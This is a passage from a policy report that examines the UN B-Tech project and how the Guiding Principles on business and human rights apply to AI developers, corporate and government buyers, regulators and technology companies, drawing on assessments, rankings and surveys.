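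It is unclear whether the developer is even directly linked to the harm, because direct linkage requires a business relationship. The Guiding Principles define business relationships broadly enough to include entities in a company's value chain, but someone who downloads a free file has signed no contract, paid nothing and perhaps given no name. If the definition is read narrowly enough to exclude that person, the developer has either contributed to the harm or is not involved in it.

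Contribution is also difficult to establish. A developer could argue that its release did not make the harm more likely, because the app maker would have used another open model. If every developer can argue this, none of them contributed, which is hard to accept when their releases together made the apps possible. Someone else may also have retrained the model to remove its safeguards. The OECD counts companies that modify and redeploy a model among those that build AI systems, so the modifier has its own responsibilities, but it remains unclear whether the original developer should have expected the modification.

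It is reasonable to conclude that the developer of an open model bears most of its responsibility before release, while it still has control. It can remove sexual images from the training data, test how easily others can strip out the safeguards, and release the model in stages. The OECD recommends considering gradual deployment as evidence about risks emerges, and places full open release at one end of the range. A developer that skipped these steps would have a weak claim to be uninvolved, though neither the Guiding Principles nor the OECD's examples specify how many precautions are enough.

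### Companies that buy AI

The taxonomy and the guidance paper are most clearly useful to companies that make AI, but far more companies buy it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights devoted its 2025 report to companies and public bodies that buy AI but do not develop it. The report drew on more than 75 written submissions, as well as interviews and consultations. It mainly covers systems built for specific tasks, so its advice only partly applies to general-purpose chatbots.

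Many businesses told the Working Group that they had only begun to identify how the AI they buy affects people. The Working Group recommends that they first find out which AI systems they and their business partners use. They should then map the effects on people in each setting, check whether a system's purpose is compatible with human rights, and repeat the assessment when they introduce a new system or circumstances change.

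Under the Guiding Principles, a company that chooses to use a system is responsible for that choice, whoever built the system. Buyers sometimes argue that the technology is somebody else's responsibility. The Working Group cites Spain's professional football league, which the data protection authority fined over the alleged lack of an impact assessment before biometric identification systems were introduced in stadiums. The league disputed the fine and said it was not responsible for processing the data.

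OHCHR's 2025 report on technology companies and AI covers both developers and deployers. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre in *United Nations*, the report recommends that companies carry out due diligence, set up effective complaints processes and report openly on their performance and risks. It recommends that states require due diligence throughout the lifecycle of an AI system, and that investors favour companies that respect human rights. OHCHR also drew attention to the often exploitative conditions of workers who label and clean data, the same problem as in the OECD's skin cancer example.

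B-Tech's next step is a Product-Level Human Rights Due Diligence Guide. It was still producing the guide when OHCHR and three partner organisations discussed the subject in Geneva on 8 July 2026, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board*. The aim is to bring human rights into product development from the start, before harm occurs and courts get involved. Speakers said that most AI products sold in Africa, Asia and Latin America come from elsewhere and take little account of local laws, data and labour markets. Pria Chetty, who heads Research ICT Africa, proposed writing human rights requirements into the technical specifications that product teams already use. For the photo app, that could mean a test on photographs of real people that the app must pass before release. An engineer would find such a test easier to act on than a general policy commitment.

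### The smart mix and the UNGPs Compass

States have to decide which of these expectations to turn into law. According to the summary of the May 2021 paper at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, B-Tech recommends a "smart mix" of measures, including regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements. This alone is little help to someone drafting a bill, since almost any set of policies could qualify.

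B-Tech developed the UNGPs Compass to make the idea more practical. The programme of the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights (2022) describes a tool, then in development, for checking whether proposed technology rules align with the Guiding Principles. The researcher Isabel Ebert did much of the groundwork, having co-written a 2021 working paper on the smart mix for AI with Ana Beduschi. *Fostering Business Respect for Human Rights in AI Governance and Beyond* (Ebert, 2024), a Harvard Kennedy School paper which she wrote to inform B-Tech with help from expert focus groups, presented a compass for policymakers. OHCHR's guide for policymakers has four stages, according to the summary of its *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation*. The photo app helps illustrate them, although that example does not come from the guide.

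1. **Define the problem and the objective.** Lawmakers would collect evidence on how people make sexualised images and whom they target, and would consult victims and experts.
2. **Look for gaps in existing law.** They would check whether data protection, cybercrime and other laws already cover the harm and whether those laws work in practice. A country might punish people who share such images but have no rule for the companies whose apps produce them.
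3. **Choose the smart mix.** The options include due diligence obligations, transparency requirements, liability rules, complaints processes, audits, certification and industry standards. Lawmakers should reflect the different kinds of involvement, so they might make an app maker liable for advertising an undressing feature but require a cloud host only to act on complaints.
4. **Design oversight and accountability.** They would decide who checks compliance and what happens to companies that fail.

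The second stage is probably the most valuable, because it discourages governments from passing a new AI law when the problem is that nobody enforces the old one. The third leaves the hardest political choice open. OHCHR wants the mix to be proportionate, but campaigners and industry lobbyists will disagree about what counts as proportionate.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights sees a shift from voluntary guidelines towards binding rules, but finds large gaps in those rules. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain systems yet allows companies to export them. The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but each signatory can decide how far to apply it to private companies acting on their own behalf.

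### When the state is the customer

Governments also buy and use AI, and people usually cannot switch to another provider if a welfare office treats them badly. In Nigeria, the government selected recipients of COVID-19 payments using automated criteria such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, which may have excluded some people who needed help. The Netherlands set up a public register of government algorithms in 2022, after a controversy over a system for detecting benefit fraud. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights cites both cases and observes that most analysis of harm from public-sector AI has been done after the fact.

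A government can act earlier when it buys AI systems. In its standard tender documents, Chile asks AI suppliers to provide statistical measures of fairness and analyse their models for bias. But the Working Group warns that officials often lack the time and technical knowledge to question vendors' claims, so a contract clause may achieve little unless someone can check what the vendor says.

OHCHR went further in a report on state obligations published on 18 June 2026. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report recommends impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in real use. In higher-risk settings, supervisory authorities should have the power to investigate companies and require audits. OHCHR also wants states to look for cumulative harms and harms to whole groups, which addresses BSR's concern about effects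 on society as a whole.

The biggest change from the 2023 advice is the emphasis on not using AI when a government cannot effectively reduce the risks. In those cases, OHCHR says governments should refrain from deploying the system or prohibit its use, particularly in policing, border control, welfare and the military. The Working Group had complained a year earlier that current legislation sets no absolute limits. It found that even the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights has no clear point at which a system must not be deployed.

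Any such limit works only if people outside the government can find out what a system does. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, OHCHR therefore recommends removing legal obstacles such as excessive claims of trade secrecy. Roehrl had proposed a stronger measure in 2024, a treaty on AI modelled on the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Under such a treaty, people could demand information about a welfare algorithm before the government switched it on, and could bring a complaint if officials refused.

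## How have companies engaged, and what are the limits of the project?

B-Tech depends on companies that choose to take part, and much of their involvement is private. The main channel is the Community of Practice, a small group of technology company representatives that had begun meeting by April 2021. Its sessions are confidential, and B-Tech publishes only the main themes, according to OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech launches Community of Practice with tech company representatives* (2021).

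OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021) lists twelve participating companies: Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, HPE, Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone. Each company agrees to nominate two people, attend every core session on due diligence or remedy, and bring its chief executive or another senior executive to a year-end discussion with the High Commissioner. Two or three outside experts join each core session as "critical friends".

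In April and May 2021, the group held three two-hour sessions on how top management deals with human rights. *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on strategic aspects of business respect* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2021) reports that all the participating companies had a clear view of their priority issues, and that assessments of specific technologies such as AI and facial recognition were becoming more common. *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on status of business respect* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2021) adds that a growing number of technology companies, though not all, were publishing human rights commitments.

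These are B-Tech's summaries of what companies told it about themselves. The project promised case studies that would not identify the companies, so an outsider cannot tell which member did what, or whether membership changed any product. A list of participants from 2021, which did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, does not show who takes part now.

B-Tech held its most public event on generative AI, a summit in Geneva, on 30 November 2023, with support from BSR and Shift, a nonprofit that specialises in business and human rights. Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit* lists the summit's aims, which included presenting the new papers and finding practical uses for the Guiding Principles. Companies, governments, academics, campaigners and investors attended. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner, told them that the many AI policy initiatives under way were mostly inconsistent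 and often gave human rights too little weight, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024).

One of the papers was an overview of company practice on human rights and responsible AI. BSR, Shift and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance that includes technology companies, supported B-Tech's work on the papers. Their support gave B-Tech access to people who knew how companies work, but it also means the overview was not fully independent of the industry.

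### The two assessments B-Tech cites

In its September 2023 statement, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, B-Tech gave two examples of companies applying the Guiding Principles to AI, one from Google and one from Microsoft. Neither example was an assessment of a generative AI product.

Google's example is BSR's October 2019 assessment of a tool, then still in development, for identifying celebrities in film and television footage. Google paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR saw a risk that the database would include people, even children, who had not agreed to be in it. According to BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), Google planned to limit the database to people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention, and to let celebrities opt out. It also planned to sell the tool only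 to approved media, entertainment and sports companies, for use on professionally filmed material.

Due diligence is supposed to produce specific design decisions like these, made before anyone could be harmed. But BSR did not review data on how well the tool performed, and Google would have little insight into how customers used it. BSR also suggested that customers, rather than Google, handle complaints from celebrities, because it presumed that celebrities would find the customers easier to approach.

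The Microsoft example is harder to defend. In June 2021 a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed a shareholder resolution asking for an independent assessment of the company's government contracts. Microsoft agreed that October, and the shareholders withdrew the resolution. The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the assessment, which covered cloud and AI services licensed to US police and immigration agencies. *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) notes that the firm's practice had helped Ruggie draft the Guiding Principles.

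The assessors who conducted Microsoft's 2023 human rights impact assessment (HRIA) concluded that the company was "at most" directly linked to harms arising from its cloud services, so the Guiding Principles would not expect it to provide remedy. Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with shareholders on technology issues, disputes this in *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*. It mainly objects that the assessors cited none of B-Tech's papers, including those on how a technology company can contribute to a harm. The assessors instead compared cloud platforms and AI to building materials that a customer can use for any purpose.

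Open MIC helped develop the shareholder resolution, so it is not a neutral critic, but it has the better argument on at least one point. The resolution concerned, among other things, a surveillance system that Microsoft developed and maintained for the New York police. Developing such a system is much closer to B-Tech's idea of contributing to harm than selling the police general computing power. Three months after the assessment came out, B-Tech presented it as an example of good practice, even though the assessment had not used B-Tech's own guidance on the central question.

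### What companies promise and what they do

In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, Microsoft still commits to continuous due diligence in line with the Guiding Principles, including formal impact assessments of specific products and sensitive regions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, says its human rights programme manages due diligence and impact assessments, in a statement collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Alphabet* (2025).

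At a session of the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights, Google's head of human rights, Alex Walden, described training staff and trying to assess products as fast as the technology changes. Sustainable Brands' *From Historic Foundations to Today's Debates on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the session's chair, Mark Hodge of Shift, urged Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic to take the lead on due diligence. By May 2026 OpenAI was advertising a post that required deep expertise in human rights standards, with a preference for candidates who had worked in or with governments, armed forces, intelligence agencies or international institutions. The advertisement does not show whether the person hired will be able to delay a product.

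A case from 2025 shows how much can depend on events outside a company's due diligence process. In August, the Guardian and two other outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific storage and AI services used by the Israeli military, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025). Microsoft used its leverage as a cloud host after journalists had exposed the problem, which suggests that its own checks had either failed to detect the use or not led it to act.

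In February, Google removed a pledge not to pursue weapons, certain surveillance systems, or anything else designed for a purpose that would breach international law or human rights. It defended the change by saying that businesses and governments needed to work together on AI that "supports national security". The new policy still promises due diligence to align with human rights, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls that reference "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*. A company can therefore keep using the language of the Guiding Principles after dropping its public commitment not to build certain technologies.

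### Surveys and rankings

B-Tech expects investors to examine human rights risks before they invest in a company. In 2024 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked Amazon, Google and Microsoft how they did this for generative AI. At the time, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2 billion. None of the three replied, and neither did the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, according to the Centre's *Big Tech remains silent about applying a human rights approach*.

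Technology companies often don't respond to public allegations of abuse. Between January 2013 and December 2023, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre made more than 700 requests to over 300 technology companies to answer such allegations. Its report *Accusations and actions* found that they answered 48% of the requests, and that the rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023. Companies with a human rights policy answered more often (62%) than those with no policy, code of conduct or transparency report (36%). Apple answered none of its 13 requests in that period, although it was a member of the Community of Practice in 2021. In July 2025, only two of 11 large companies, Foxconn and Samsung, responded to a report on gender-based harm before it was published, according to the Centre's *Tech companies respond to allegations of gender-based harm*.

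A company's reply to a campaign group is a weak measure of how the company treats people. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cautions in its *Company Response Mechanism* that response rates do not reflect a company's actual conduct.

In 2025 Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme, scored 14 large technology companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies on governance, free expression and privacy. For the third time in a row no company scored above 50%, and most did not regularly assess how their targeted advertising and enforcement of their own rules affect human rights (Ranking Digital Rights, *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts*, 2025). Microsoft came first with 50%, followed by Alphabet with 49% and Meta with 47%, while Amazon tied for last with 27% (Altiorem, *Ranking digital rights*). The ranking does not include OpenAI or Anthropic,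 and it covers only policies that were active on 1 August 2024 (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025).

The broadest survey, the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Most of the companies are not technology companies. The survey used a language model to analyze companies' public documents and record a practice only where the text explicitly described it. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

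| Type of impact assessment for AI | Companies that report doing it |
|---|---|
| Data protection | 18% |
| Privacy | 14% |
| Environmental | 11% |
| Human rights | 7% |
| Ethical | 5% |

About 72% of companies did not report any impact assessment of AI. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO warn that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction", so more companies may have done assessments than reported them. The method also would not detect whether a reported assessment was superficial.

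None of these figures measures B-Tech's effect. The five companies in the 2025 ranking that had joined the Community of Practice in 2021 averaged 46%, against about 34% for the other nine. The project may not explain that gap, because companies that already had human rights staff were probably more likely to join. Twitter was also a member, and after Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X, its score had the largest fall in the ranking's history. To isolate B-Tech's influence, a researcher would have to track members before and after they joined, compare them with similar companies that didn't join, and see internal decisions that are now confidential.

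### Objections and replies

Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) attacked the "facade of self-regulation" and called for binding rules. It criticised technology companies, not B-Tech or the Guiding Principles, and B-Tech can reply that it has always asked governments to regulate as well. According to Research ICT Africa, the OECD's representative argued at the July 2026 discussion in Geneva that the Guiding Principles and similar standards already provide the due diligence framework companies need, and that the problem is a lack of harmonised implementation and enforcement. This argument supports the content of the standards, but it also largely supports Amnesty's case for binding rules, because B-Tech cannot enforce the standards.

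Working closely with companies also risks lending them credibility. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a network of civil society organisations mainly from the global South, asked OHCHR for safeguards against "corporate capture". CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum calls for stronger regulation, transparency and accountability* summarises its submission. The forum was writing about AI governance in general, but its concern applies to a confidential group whose members meet the High Commissioner every year. Confidentiality lets staff discuss failed safeguards, which few company lawyers would allow in public, but it is much harder to justify for basic facts such as who belongs to the group and what each member has changed. B-Tech could publish those facts every year without revealing what anyone said.

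The forum also called on governments and companies to provide effective remedies and accessible complaints channels. But the Guiding Principles themselves limit remedy, because they expect none from a company that is only directly linked to a harm. Open MIC's dispute with Microsoft's assessors shows how important that classification is. B-Tech's broader account of contribution helps only if assessors use it. Complaints channels can also fail to reach the people who need them. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 16% of companies let users both have their data deleted and stop AI systems from processing it. Those options are for users, and the woman whose colleague made a nude image of her never used the app.

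Speakers in Geneva in 2026 complained that due diligence often becomes a compliance exercise that companies complete before their products reach Africa, Asia or Latin America. Pria Chetty of Research ICT Africa argued that a product can comply fully where it was designed "and still fail the community that receives it". The criticism is of how companies apply the Guiding Principles, since the Principles themselves require companies to repeat their assessments as conditions change. Japanese participants replied that voluntary standards take effect only through developers' everyday choices about data, testing and safeguards. Google's assessment of its celebrity tool supports that view, because it led to planned restrictions on who could buy the tool and whose faces it would contain. B-Tech plans to publish a product-level guide to make such cases more common.

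A related objection is that the people most affected have little say. In *Tech sector transparency*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre blames opaque policies and inaccessible companies for deepening impunity in over half the world. Its criticism is of companies, not B-Tech, but B-Tech's early membership had the same imbalance, with ten of the twelve companies American and two European. The project has since included people from other regions, such as the African and Latin American speakers at the Geneva event. Chetty wants more than speaking slots, and called on data protection regulators to set red lines for data collection and give communities workable ways to withdraw consent, and on competition regulators to examine how AI affects local labour.

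The most fundamental objection is that the Guiding Principles, and the human rights law behind them, centre on individuals. OHCHR's 2026 advice on cumulative harms partly answers BSR's concern about effects on society as a whole, but catastrophic risks raise a separate problem. The severity test would make an AI system that could help cause mass deaths a top priority for any company, since the harm would be grave, widespread and irreversible. But much of the rest of the process assumes that a company can consult the people at risk, learn from complaints and remedy harm afterwards. Only prevention matters for a disaster on that scale, and the Guiding Principles do not specify how low the probability must be before a company may go ahead.

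### A treaty or soft law

In 2014 the Human Rights Council set up a working group of governments to draft a binding treaty on transnational companies and human rights. The Business and Human Rights Centre (formerly the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre) later held an event, *Beyond self-regulation*, on whether a treaty could bind technology companies.

The case for a treaty is that voluntary standards are weak and companies are far from the people they harm. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's data, 77% of the technology companies linked to allegations had their headquarters in the global North. A treaty could require their home countries to regulate what they do abroad and hear claims from foreign victims. It would also make it harder for a company to drop a commitment when its commercial interests change, as Google did.

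But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. If the United States didn't ratify, the treaty would affect most of the companies B-Tech has worked with only through their business in other countries. Negotiations are also slow, and a text that enough governments could accept might be weaker than the Guiding Principles.

The alternative is to develop soft law, meaning standards without legal force, that legislators later adopt. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive did this by making human rights due diligence a legal duty for some large companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that such laws suit technology especially well because they make companies look for new risks themselves instead of waiting for a government to legislate against each one. On this view, B-Tech's detailed guidance is valuable even if few companies follow it voluntarily,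 because it gives legislators and courts definitions they can use.

Some evidence suggests that legal force matters. Only 13% of the companies in the survey by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO said they followed a formal AI governance framework, but 53% of those named the EU's AI Act, far more than named any voluntary standard on the list. Ranking Digital Rights found that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had improved most since 2022, becoming more open about their own governance. It attributes the improvement to a regulatory crackdown in China and pressure from international investors. All three still disclosed nothing about government demands to restrict content or hand over user data.
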